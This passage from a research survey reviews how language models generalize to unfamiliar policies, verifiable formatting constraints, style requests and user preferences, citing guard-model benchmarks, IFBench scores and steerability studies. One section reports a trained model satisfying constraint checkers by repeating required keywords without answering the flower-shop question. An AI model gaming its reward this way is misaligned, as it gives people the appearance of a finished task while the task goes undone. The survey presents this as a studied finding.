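*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) compared guards on two quite different kinds of policy. The paper's own guard judges records of AI agents at work, where an action such as sending a document may be fine in one company and forbidden in another. Its dataset, AdaptiveSafety, has 10,939 training examples and 1,000 test examples, with policies of up to 100 rules. Some examples change only a permission or an exception in the policy, and others change only what the agent did. The table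 shows how often each model correctly judged whether there was a violation. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Model | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72.1% | 80.9% |
| Jev | 82.4% | 83.6% |

AdaGuard and DynaGuard each beat the other on the kind of policy they were trained on. AdaGuard was 13 points ahead of GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, on its own test and 6 points behind it on DynaBench, DynaGuard's test. DynaGuard was 3 points behind GPT-5.2 on DynaBench and 12 points behind on AdaGuard's test. Both guards use unfamiliar policies to some extent, but much of what they learned is specific to their training data. Feng and colleagues themselves state that AdaGuard's DynaBench result doesn't establish that it transfers to new policies without further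 training.

General-purpose models are also unreliable on new policies. On AdaptiveSafety, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of violations, but 31% of its alarms were false. It identified exactly which rules the agent had broken, if any, in 53% of cases, compared with 77% for AdaGuard. On DynaBench, GPT-5.2 scored higher on this measure, with 83% to AdaGuard's 71%. Jev, a hosted model that gives a separate probability for each rule, performed most evenly. Hoover and colleagues had also found that language models judge best when they consider one rule at a time, and labelled their training data that way.

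OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models released in October 2025, to reason in writing about whatever policy a developer supplies. The method came from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to match the judgments of human experts. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tests whether models can apply several policies at once and get every label right. The larger model succeeded in 46.3% of cases, compared with 32.5% for the model it started from, 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. These figures look low partly because a single wrong label fails the whole case. For example, a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time, assuming its errors were independent.

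According to OpenAI, reasoning helps these models generalize to newly written policies. The published results don't test this directly, because they don't separate policies used in training from new ones. On two public datasets, the larger model's F1 was only about 2.5 points higher than its starting model's. OpenAI acknowledges that a traditional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than a model that reads the policy.

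A guard can succeed on a new safety policy without reading it. *PolicyMem* (2026) describes a classifier that compares content with a stored memory of policies. The paper trained the classifier on four lists of harms, then tested it on a fifth with everything about that list removed from memory. Performance stayed strong whichever list was left out, since unsafe content still resembled the remaining policies more than safe content did. Lists of harms overlap so much that a good score on an unseen one may reflect a general sense of what is unsafe. Examples that keep the content fixed and change the policy, like those in AdaptiveSafety, are a better test because a guard that ignores the policy must get some of them wrong.

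### What makes written preferences transfer

The strongest evidence concerns the variety of preferences in training. Hoover and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on different mixtures of standard safety datasets and their own varied rules, which include no list of safety harms. The table shows F1 on DynaBench and on WildGuard's test of ordinary safety.

| Training data | DynaBench | WildGuard |
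|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 41.0 |
| Safety data | 33.3 | 79.6 |
| Varied rules | 75.4 | 68.0 |
| Half of each | 66.7 | 77.2 |
| Half of each, with more examples | 71.8 | 74.5 |

Training on varied rules improved the model's safety judgments by 27 points, while training on safety data improved its judgments on varied rules by less than 7 points. Learning to apply many kinds of rules seems to teach a more general skill than learning one kind thoroughly.

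Training with very little variety in policies can stop a model from using the policy at all. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports experiments with five policies for judging images, arranged on a scale. A model trained by imitation on the policy at one end called every image safe and scored 0% on the other four. Training under a single policy does not require a model to use the policy's text, much as with the models trained on generic system messages. Reinforcement learning on the same data generalized better.

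More examples of the same kind help much less. A version of Janus trained on a third of the messages scored 4.14, almost as high as the full version's 4.17. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding policies from one benchmark's training set to the data for a 0.6-billion-parameter guard raised its score on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3, but improved its scores on DynaBench and a third benchmark only a little. The contrasting examples in AdaGuard's data add a different kind of variety. Like training on opposed preferences for the same request, they make the correct answer depend on the specification. Feng and colleagues did not measure how much these examples contributed.

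Knowledge from pretraining also matters, most clearly on unfamiliar policies. AdaGuard comes in three sizes, all trained on the same examples. On its own test, the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 82.6%, only 7 points below the largest. On DynaBench, the smallest scored 51.4%, about the same as guessing and 25 points below the largest. The small model had learned to handle policies like those in its training data, but not to apply policies in general. Similarly, the smallest version of MetaAligner, with 1.1 billion parameters, improved little on most of the new objectives.

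Larger models differ in capacity as well as knowledge, so these comparisons can't separate the two. Lee, Park and colleagues partly checked this by training different base models on the Janus data. Llama 3 8B averaged 4.34 across the five groups of test messages, compared with 4.32 for the older, larger Llama 2 13B and 4.19 for Llama 2 7B. Better pretraining can therefore make up for fewer parameters, although the scores reflect general writing quality as well as attention to preferences.

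There is less evidence on whether training on stated reasons helps. Hoover and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on their varied rules. With labels alone, it scored 75.9 on DynaBench, which tests the kind of rule it had trained on, and 53.2 on WildGuard, which tests ordinary safety, a task it had not trained on. When part of the data included written explanations of the labels and reinforcement learning followed, it scored about the same on DynaBench (75.4) but about 15 points higher on WildGuard (68.0). Either the explanations or the reinforcement learning could be responsible for the gain, since the study added both together.

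Any benefit from written reasoning seems to come mainly during training. The 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard scored 73.1 on DynaBench when it reasoned in writing before each verdict and 72.5 when it answered at once. It was trained on explanations of why a conversation broke a rule. None of these experiments tested whether a model applies a new rule better when it is also told the rule's purpose. For example, a guard model could be told that a company forbids discounts because a tribunal once made an airline honor a refund its chatbot had offered by mistake.

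## New constraints that a program can check

Language models judged many of the answers in the experiments on written preferences, so mistakes by the judge could have raised or lowered the scores. A few lines of code can check some preferences instead, such as a set word count for an email or a requirement that it have twice as many statements as questions. Checking with code largely removes scoring errors.

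That error can be large. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun et al., 2026) compared a language-model judge's verdicts on 108 responses with those of a benchmark's official programs. According to the programs, 81 responses satisfied every constraint. The judge rejected 29 of these and accepted 4 of the 27 that broke a constraint. Its verdicts therefore gave a compliance rate of 52%, when the correct rate was 75%.

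When a language model wrote a separate checking function for each constraint, the functions accepted no bad responses but rejected 15 of the 81 good ones. Even a correct program checks only what it was written to check, so an email that repeats the word "boiler" 20 times would pass a check for a 20-word limit.

### IFEval, IFBench and the gap between them

The standard test of this kind is IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. It has about 540 requests and 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum length, a required keyword or an answer in capital letters. Models with only 2 billion parameters now score above 80% on it. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that developers often train on artificial examples of such constraints. The technical report for one model, Nemotron-4 340B, describes taking the constraints from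 IFEval's own list. A high score can therefore mean either that a model follows constraints in general or that it has learned only these 25.

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to tell the two apart. It has 58 new types of constraint, some suggested by users of language models and some written to test basic skills such as counting and copying. One requires a response to contain two statements for every question. Others require every third word to be in French, or the length of every word to be a prime number. The researchers attached most of the constraints to previously unpublished requests from real users, and people checked that each constraint suited its request. The benchmark reports both a strict score and a loose one, which ignores some formatting and the first or last line of a response. An opening line such as "Here is your summary" can break a rule about the first word without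 making the summary worse.

Leading models did much worse on the new constraint types. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measured GPT-4.1 at 87.8% on IFEval and 39.5% on IFBench, and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 89.3% and 36.1%. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints.

The gap is larger than novelty alone would produce, because the new constraints were also chosen to be difficult. Writing only in words of prime length would be harder than writing at least 300 words, even for a model trained on neither. Experiments that control what a model trains on give better evidence of how far the skill of following constraints transfers.

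### Scores in 2026

Scores on IFBench have risen substantially. The most consistent measurements come from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company that runs 294 prompts five times each and checks the responses by rule (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Its *IFBench Benchmark* page ranked Grok 4.3 first in November 2026. The table also includes Artificial Analysis scores that Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, reported in May, and scores that Qwen, Alibaba's model developer, published in August.

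| Model | IFBench score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 (medium effort) | 83.3% | Artificial Analysis |
| MiniMax-M3 | 82.9% | Artificial Analysis |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 82.8% | Qwen |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1% | Ai2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | Ai2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | Qwen |
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.5% | Qwen |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.2% | Qwen |

The gap between IFEval and *IFBench* scores has narrowed but not closed. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Qwen3.5-27B at 95.0% on IFEval, the highest score among its open models, and at 76.5% on *IFBench*. The difference is 18.5 points, compared with 48 points for GPT-4.1.

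These scores are weaker evidence of generalization than the first ones. Pyatkin and colleagues released their code in 2025, so developers can now train on the 58 constraint types or on close imitations. We would expect this ranking if some developers had trained for such constraints and others had not. Qwen reports 79.5% for its 27-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, although Opus did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Ai2 also found that scores cluster by model family and don't follow general ability. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that training a model in coding or tool use rarely makes it better at following complex instructions.

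In May, Jackson also said that IFBench, unlike most benchmarks, had not saturated. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its main index "due to saturation", because it no longer distinguished frontier models well enough. The Claude models' scores suggest that it still distinguishes some of them. Testing whether current models can follow a truly new type of constraint would require a new set of constraints.

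### Training on some constraints and testing on others

Pyatkin and colleagues also wrote 29 types of constraint for training. They added these and IFEval's 25 types to ordinary requests, with up to six constraints per request, and used a list of conflicting types to avoid combining them in a request. They then trained small models from 2024 by reinforcement learning. For each request, the model wrote 16 responses, and programs scored each one on the constraints it satisfied. Training then made the responses that scored above the group's average more likely.

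| Starting model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 81.1% → 92.2% | 25.5% → 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7% → 89.1% | 31.3% → 45.9% |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7% → 74.5% | 16.7% → 44.6% |

The training included all of IFEval's constraint types, so the IFEval gains don't show generalization to new types. The IFBench gains do, although some of IFBench's 58 test types closely resemble some of the 29 training types. For example, one training type requires a palindrome, and one test type requires ten. Another constraint, to place a keyword at a given position in a given sentence, has practically the same wording in both lists. The 19-point gain for Tülu 3 therefore reflects both transfer to new types and practice on similar ones.

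The gain also varied by constraint group. Tülu 3's score rose from 7.0% to 48.1% on rules about individual words and from 35.2% to 64.3% on formatting, but only from 45.3% to 53.1% on counting.

Li and colleagues' results help separate degrees of novelty. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on IFEval requests and on versions with one constraint altered, which made the set of acceptable responses larger, smaller, partly overlapping with the original or entirely different. For example, a requirement of 100 to 200 words might become 50 to 300, 120 to 150, 150 to 250 or 300 to 400, respectively. Many of the training pairs contrasted a response that fitted one version with a response that fitted only the other, so identifying the better response required using the constraint.

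| Test requests | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2% | 90.7% | 19.5 |
| IFEval with one constraint altered (average) | 53.4% | 66.9% | 13.5 |
| IFBench | 26.5% | 32.0% | 5.5 |

More than two thirds of the gain carried over to altered constraints, but just over a quarter carried over to new types. The tests differ in difficulty, so these shares are only a rough guide. The altered constraints were also less new to this model, which had trained on alterations of the same kinds.

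The training method seems to matter less for new constraint types than for familiar ones. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 on the same prompts with either reinforcement learning or DPO. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 10 points higher on IFEval (89.7% against 79.7%) but only about 1 point higher on IFBench (30.6% against 29.3%).

Written reasoning may help more. Pyatkin and colleagues started from a Llama 3.1 8B model with no earlier chat training and had it reason before answering. It scored 54.1% on IFBench, almost 10 points above Tülu 3, which comes from the same base model, but scored 4 points below Tülu 3 on IFEval. The two models differed in both earlier training and reasoning, so either could explain the result.

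Zhang, Yao and colleagues trained models on failed responses by adapting hindsight experience replay, which had let a robot arm learn from missed targets. If a response satisfies three constraints out of five, their program deletes the other two from the request and counts the response as a success on the shortened request. With this method, Qwen3-4B improved from 29.9% to 40.5% on IFBench, compared with 36.9% for reinforcement learning that rewards the share of constraints satisfied. The training data included Pyatkin and colleagues' training constraints, so the constraint types in the test were again new but related.

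### Ranges, categories and combinations

Pyatkin and colleagues ran three further experiments on Tülu 3 that isolate particular kinds of novelty. They tested the first two only on IFEval, so those two don't measure performance on IFBench's constraint types.

The first experiment changed the numbers in familiar constraints. For "at most N sentences", for example, N ranged from 20 to 40 in training and from 1 to 20 in testing. Models trained on such separate ranges extrapolated poorly, consistently scoring lower than models trained on the test range. One possible cause in this example is that a model can satisfy every limit from 20 to 40 by habitually writing 15 sentences, regardless of the number requested, and this habit fails when the limit is 5. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range alone, and often better.

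In the second, the researchers left out one category of constraint at a time. Removing length or keyword constraints from training did the most harm. Removing rules about capital letters or output format made little difference, and the model still scored about 90%. But the untrained model already satisfied 94.2% of the format constraints and 82.9% of those about capitals, compared with 79.3% for keywords and 68.6% for length, so the categories that seemed to need training most were those with the most room for improvement. The results therefore may not mean that formatting skills transfer from other constraints while length and keywords need their own practice.

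The third experiment varied the maximum number of constraints in each training request. Allowing up to five or six gave better results than allowing up to three, even though IFEval's requests have at most three constraints and IFBench's at most two. The best IFBench scores came from training with more than one constraint per request. The experiment doesn't directly test recombination. That would require withholding a particular pair of constraints from training, such as a word limit and a ban on commas, while training on each of them separately.

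Scores also depend on where the constraint appears in the conversation. In a multi-turn version of IFBench, the user receives an ordinary answer and then asks for a rewrite that obeys a constraint. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 34.7% on single-turn requests after training only on rewrites, and 45.9% after training only on single-turn requests. Training on a mixture of the two raised the single-turn score to 54.8% and also gave the best score on rewrites.

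### Satisfying the constraint at the expense of the task

The training lowered Tülu 3's score on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to judge answers to ordinary requests, from 33.5 to 21.3. But its scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning changed by about 2 points or less, so the model kept most of its abilities.

Pyatkin and colleagues found the same pattern on the constrained requests themselves. They removed the constraints from the prompts and had GPT-4.1 score how well each response answered the rest of the prompt. The untrained model scored higher on both benchmarks, although the trained model satisfied more constraints.

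In an extreme example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. It also required at least 972 words, four keywords, the word "interview" at least five times and six highlighted phrases. The response repeats the required words in bold type over and over. The programs rewarded only meeting the constraints, so training gave the model no reason to solve the problem.

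To correct this, they added a general reward model to the scoring. A response that satisfied some constraints earned a bonus of 1 if its general score was above a threshold and lost 0.5 otherwise. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to 30%, only 4.5 points above the untrained model's. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the loss in instruction following as slight, which is fair for IFEval, at 86.1%, but most of the gain on new types of constraint was lost. The corrected model had trained for 1,100 steps, compared with about 2,000 in a typical run, so shorter training may account for part of the difference.

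This trade-off makes released models harder to compare, because IFBench does not score the quality of the answer. Pyatkin and colleagues found that, of four older models, Qwen2.5-72B had the most negative correlation between its constraint scores and the judge's ratings, which suggests that it favoured constraints over the main request. A model in 2026 could score low on IFBench partly because it favours the main request, but the published scores aren't enough to confirm this.

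### From formatting rules to tone and values

Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints may seem contrived and that many constraints people use in practice are hard to verify. Ai2 replies that although each rule may look arbitrary, users often ask for several things at once, and missing one can ruin the answer. This is a good argument that IFBench measures attention to detail, but it is less clear that the benchmark measures generalization to new preferences about tone or values.

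An instruction can be hard to follow because it is hard to carry out or because what it requires depends on the situation. "Use only words with prime lengths" has one clear meaning, but the model has to keep track of letters while it writes. "Be gentle with a tenant who is behind on rent" is easy to carry out once the model has inferred from the situation what it requires. Pretraining data also contains many examples of gentle writing and hardly any of prime-length prose. A model can therefore fail IFBench and still adapt well to an unfamiliar tone, or pass it and misunderstand what a user values.

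Li and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They trained a model only on constraints that code can check, then tested it on FollowBench, which includes requests about style and situation and uses GPT-4o mini as the judge. The model's score rose from 50.9% to 55.4%. Some of that gain may come from FollowBench's own formatting constraints, and the judge makes errors of the kind described above.

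Li and colleagues also tested SPAR, an earlier method in which a model corrects its own failed responses. It improved performance on checkable constraints but worsened it on judged ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFBench score rose from 26.5% to 33.7%, slightly more than with their own method, but its FollowBench score fell from 50.9% to 29.6%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the IFBench score rose by 5 points and the FollowBench score fell by 8.

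## How evenly released models follow requests across preference space

IFBench records only whether a response satisfies a constraint. That works for a word limit, but not for a request such as "make this slightly more formal", where the model may do too much or too little, or change something else as well. Benchmarks built from real conversations contain mostly common requests, so a model can score well on them while handling unusual ones badly. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) designed a test of released models that addresses both problems.

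### Texts and requests as points on a map

In this test, a model rewrites a passage to order. Programs score every passage on four attributes:

- **Reading difficulty** is a US school grade, equal to 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59.
- **Formality** depends on parts of speech. Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise it, while pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it.
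- **Diversity of vocabulary** reflects how far a passage runs before it starts repeating words.
- **Length** is the number of words.

Chang and colleagues scored 8,303 passages from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television recaps on four attributes. They rescaled each attribute so that the middle 95% of passages ran from 0 to 1. For reading difficulty, 0 and 1 correspond roughly to third and thirteenth grade. Each passage is then a point with four coordinates, and each request is a target point in the same space.

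The researchers chose 64 passages, favouring rare kinds so that the selection covered the space more evenly. For each passage, they created 32 targets by moving three randomly chosen attributes up or down by 0.1 to 0.7 and leaving the fourth unchanged. "More formal but shorter" therefore counts as much as "more formal and longer", although people ask for the second far more often. The prompt describes the size of each change, using "slightly" for less than 0.2 and "much" for more than 0.5. The scoring groups changes into the same bands, so it doesn't penalize a model because these words are vague.

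Let z₀ be the position of the original passage, z* the target and ẑ the position of the rewrite. The steering error is the distance by which the rewrite misses:

steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖.

This error has one part along the requested direction and another at right angles to it. Chang and colleagues scale them differently:

miscalibration = (error along the requested direction) / ‖z* − z₀‖

orthogonality = (error at right angles) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖.

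Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot as a share of the requested change. Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the change the model made.

Suppose a landlord's notice scores 0.7 for reading difficulty and 0.6 for formality. The landlord asks a model to lower the difficulty to 0.3 and keep the formality the same. The model's version scores 0.4 for difficulty and 0.3 for formality. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, because the model made three quarters of the requested change in difficulty. Orthogonality is 0.3/√(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.71, because formality fell as much as difficulty did.

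Orthogonality measures errors at right angles to the requested change. These include uneven changes to the requested attributes, although Chang and colleagues describe such errors as side effects. If a user asks for two attributes to rise by 0.4 each, and the model raises one by 0.6 and the other by 0.2, orthogonality is 0.45 even though no other attribute changed. A model that returns the passage unchanged scores well on this measure because it has made no movement at right angles to the request.

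### Unusual combinations are harder

Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for attribute levels picked at random. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, did slightly better at 0.429. For a request to move three attributes by 0.4 each, returning the original passage unchanged would give an error of 0.69. The models were therefore following the requests, but they usually missed the requested levels by a wide margin.

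Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for the 70B version. Orthogonality improved much less. Even Llama 3.3 70B had a median of 0.718, so a typical rewrite moved about 46 degrees off the requested direction.

The errors were also uneven across preference space. Texts that are harder to read are usually more formal. Llama 3.3 70B had a steering error of 0.404 on requests that followed this correlation and 0.535 on requests that went against it, such as "harder to read but less formal". GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model showed the same pattern. When users asked for harder text without mentioning formality, Llama 3.3 70B tended to raise formality anyway.

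Readability and formality scores can vary separately because the readability formula counts syllables and sentence lengths, while the formality formula counts parts of speech. Still, some of the gap may arise because informal prose that is hard to read is difficult for anyone to write.

Chang and colleagues also ran the test on passages drawn without the adjustment for rarity. The results were similar or slightly worse, so rare kinds of passage are not the main problem. The researchers generated the targets the same way both times, so this comparison doesn't show that rare requests are as easy as common ones.

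### Prompting, repeated sampling and training

Chang and colleagues tried several remedies on Llama 3.1 8B. Better prompts mainly brought the amount of change closer to the request. When they removed the standard prompt's instruction to change nothing else and added specific editing advice, such as to combine short sentences, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444. Orthogonality stayed high with every prompt.

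Repeated sampling showed that the model could produce good rewrites but rarely did. The researchers generated up to 128 rewrites per request and kept the one closest to the target. With four rewrites, the median error fell to 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's error on a single attempt. Each further doubling lowered it by at most 0.031, so it was still about 0.25 or higher with 128 rewrites. This method requires a program that can measure the distance to the target, and no such program exists for most preferences.

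The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reduce the model's steering error, training on only two attributes, reading difficulty and formality. Each training request was to change one attribute and leave the other alone. They tested the model on new passages, with single-attribute requests like these and with requests to change both attributes at once. The table gives averages. "Usual" pairs move both attributes in the same direction, and "unusual" pairs move them in opposite directions.

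| Measure | Before training | Best of 128, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering error, one attribute | 0.300 | 0.210 | 0.119 |
| Miscalibration, one attribute | 0.986 | 0.683 | 0.294 |
| Orthogonality, one attribute | 0.147 | 0.121 | 0.160 |
| Orthogonality, usual pairs | 0.216 | 0.238 | 0.322 |
| Orthogonality, unusual pairs | 0.330 | 0.341 | 0.317 |

On one-attribute requests, a single attempt by the trained model came closer to the target than the best of 128 attempts by the untrained model. Nearly all of the improvement was in the amount of change, since orthogonality rose slightly.

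The two-attribute requests test recombination, because the model had trained on each attribute but never on both together. The gap in orthogonality between usual and unusual pairs fell from 0.114 to 0.005, which Chang and colleagues read as better independent control of the two attributes. However, the gap closed mainly because usual pairs got worse, from 0.216 to 0.322, while unusual pairs barely improved, from 0.330 to 0.317. The map had only two attributes and both were requested, so these figures show how far the model was from the right mixture of the two and can't measure unrequested changes.

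Less copying may explain some of the increase for usual pairs. Returning a passage unchanged keeps orthogonality low, and the model did this in 135 of 1,024 test requests before training and in none after. The trained model makes larger changes, so it may still get closer to two-attribute targets overall, but there is only weak evidence that it learned to combine the attributes in the right proportions.

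Individual rewrites show what the trained model did learn. One request was to make a Reddit post more formal but easier to read. The untrained model replaced short words with longer ones, which raised the reading level by about seven grades. The trained model also used longer words, adding about 3.5 grades, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, which lowered the reading level by 3.9 grades. Chang and colleagues picked this example because it showed the largest improvement. In another example, the trained model made a news story less formal by adding words like "totally". These lengthened the sentences and raised the reading level from grade 9.9 to 12.6, although the user had not asked for harder text.

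### Style words that bring other styles with them

Users are more likely to ask for a friendly answer than for a particular mix of nouns and pronouns. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 style words such as "friendly", collected from the prompts in 125 research papers. The eight models tested included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, so these results are more recent, though they don't cover the companies' strongest models.

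Each model answered the same message with and without an instruction such as "Please be friendly in your response", at about the same length. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, compared the two answers on each of the 13 styles. If friendliness had no effect on professionalism, the friendly answer would be judged more professional about half the time. In everyday conversation, this happened in 37.6% of comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B and only 16% for Gemma 4 31B. Loss of professionalism was the top-ranked side effect in everyday conversation for six of the eight models.

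Across all pairs of different styles, asking for one style moved the win rate on the other an average of 16.6 percentage points away from 50%. Many of these shifts are harmless or even implied by the request. For example, an expert answer usually sounds more professional. Other shifts depend on which of the two styles the user asks for. In everyday conversation, asking for a helpful answer made it more outgoing, but asking for an outgoing answer made it less helpful.

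Cho and colleagues examined the wording of Gemma 4 E4B's answers to find out why friendlier answers seemed less professional. Friendly answers contained more words like "wonderful" and "lovely", along with reassurance and offers of further help. The same words made the answers seem both friendly and less professional, so it may be impossible to remove this side effect completely without losing some of the style the user wanted.

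The attempts to correct side effects support this. For each model and type of conversation, the researchers tried four remedies on the top-ranked side effect. The table shows the average change in win rates, in percentage points. A positive number for the affected style means a change in the intended direction. The results for prompting cover all eight models, and those for the other remedies cover the six open ones.

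| Remedy | Requested style | Affected style |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning the affected style in the prompt | −13.5 | +28.5 |
| Adjusting the model's internal activations | −21.9 | +19.2 |
| DPO | −26.9 | +29.8 |
| Training by imitation | −22.1 | +26.6 |

Prompting had the best balance of gains and losses here, though it had done little to reduce side effects in the rewriting test. One likely reason is that Cho and colleagues named the affected style, as in "friendly but professional", whereas Chang and colleagues told the model not to change anything else. A user who knows which attribute is at risk can partly protect it by naming it. The two tests also measure different things, since a single judge model determines what counts as "professional" here.

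### Answers that exist but are hard to reach

A poor result can mean that the model is unable to write what the user wants, or that the user can't get the model to write it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two. The user's total loss is

(best conceivable output − best output the model can produce) + (best output the model can produce − output the user gets),

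where each term stands for the output's value to that user. The first difference is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap.

To measure only the second, they had a model rewrite a news headline in a particular style, then asked people to get the same model to reproduce the rewritten headline. The model could produce this target, because it had just written it. Participants saw both headlines and had five attempts. Their prompts could not include the words that the rewrite had added, so that they couldn't simply dictate the target.

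Other people rated headlines from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models, and were "very satisfied" with only about 18% of them. The last attempt was closer to the target than the first in 47% of cases, so revising the prompt helped no more than chance.

The test is stricter than ordinary use, because a user who wants a witty headline will normally accept many. It measures both people's skill at describing a style and the model's ability to follow the description. A related experiment with image models suggests that some apparent progress is luck. When a language model rewrote people's first prompts without seeing the target image, its best result achieved 52% of the improvement people made in the same number of attempts.

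In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) used a program instead of people to make the requests. They asked small models for stories with a formality between 0 and 1 and scored the results with a classifier. After each attempt, the program told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal and gave the requested and measured scores. They call a formality level reachable from a given opening message if some permitted input produces it, and controllable if it is reachable from nearly all openings, at least 90% in this experiment.

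A limited number of samples can miss a reachable level. If the scale has N bands, and a tester wants to find every band that receives at least a share p of the outputs, with a chance of at most δ of missing any, the number of samples must be at least N and at least

log(δ/N) / log(1 − p).

With ten bands and both p and δ at 0.05, this comes to 104 samples per opening. The result holds for any model, but only for the kinds of prompt and opening that the tester sampled.

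Without examples in the prompt, none of the three main models covered the whole formality scale within five turns, and all tended towards formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole scale by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. Feedback often made the models overshoot, turning a story that was too formal into one that was too informal.

Like hypervolume, coverage of the scale does not depend on which request produced which output. Given examples and feedback, Qwen3-4B also followed individual requests well, with a median error of 0.09. Without examples, even the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was off by about 0.25 on average, not much better than the 0.33 expected from random levels.

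### Extending a preference to related situations

In these tests, the request includes the preference. In a long conversation, a user may mention a preference once and expect the model to apply it later to something related. *Towards Natural Personalization* tests this with 100 invented users, each with ten preferences that appear in the conversation and three "generalized" ones that do not. For example, someone who wants cruelty-free cosmetics, home-cooked food and exercise in nature might also prefer eco-friendly cleaning products. The models have to infer the unstated preference when the user asks for a recommendation.

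The study tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 70B, two Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (released in April 2026). Users revealed their preferences through experiences spread over several sessions, in a history of about 37,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the answers for awareness of the preference, fit with it and general quality.

A one-sentence reminder to recall the user's preferences helped to separate inability to make the necessary inferences from failure to make them unprompted, both of which lowered the models' scores on generalized preferences. With the reminder, every model outside the GPT-5 series scored higher on generalized preferences than it had on the original ones without the reminder. These models could therefore make many of the inferences but didn't make them unprompted. The GPT-5 models, which already used preferences more often, also improved,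 but their scores on generalized preferences stayed below their unprompted scores on the original ones.

Some of the expected inferences are also debatable. One invented user likes street food, quirky guesthouses and unconventional make-up, and models are scored on whether they infer that she dislikes blockbuster films. Plenty of people with those tastes enjoy blockbusters, so a model that recommends one may be right not to guess. A low score on generalized preferences doesn't always mean the answer was bad.

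Models can also fail to generalize a preference because they lose track of it. GPT-5's scores fell steadily as the history grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens, and fell again when the unrelated material came after the preference instead of around it. Scores were also lower when users expressed preferences indirectly. With the most relevant earlier exchanges repeated in the prompt, the larger Qwen3 model scored 4.45 out of 5 for awareness when users had stated a preference directly, but 3.70 when they had only revealed it through experience. A memory system that summarized earlier sessions raised the 3.70 to 4.29.

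### How training can make one side harder to reach

The training that prepares a model for release may cause some of this unevenness. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer tested this in October 2026, in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, with GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama 3.1 model and a Gemma 4 model. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers that fall on opposite sides of a value dimension, such as favouring individual choice or favouring the group. For each of six dimensions, they trained a separate copy of the model towards each side.

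All the models could initially follow either side when told to. As training went on, they chose the trained side by default and became less able to follow the opposite side, even under explicit instructions. The same decline appeared on questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training. It occurred with imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning, and was worse when training allowed the model to move further from its starting point. The models lost this ability later in free writing, so some could still argue for a view they no longer chose in multiple-choice questions.

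A model might fail this way because it refuses the instruction or because it can no longer identify which answer fits. To distinguish these causes, Dierking and colleagues described one side to the model and asked which of the two answers expressed it. On most questions where the model failed to follow instructions, it also failed this test.

Released models are trained with many aims at once, so they are unlikely to lose as much of their ability to follow other preferences as these deliberately one-sided copies did. But the experiment does show that a strong default can damage that ability. Further training on the recognition questions alone restored much of what was lost, while the model mostly kept its default.

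## What models do when preferences conflict

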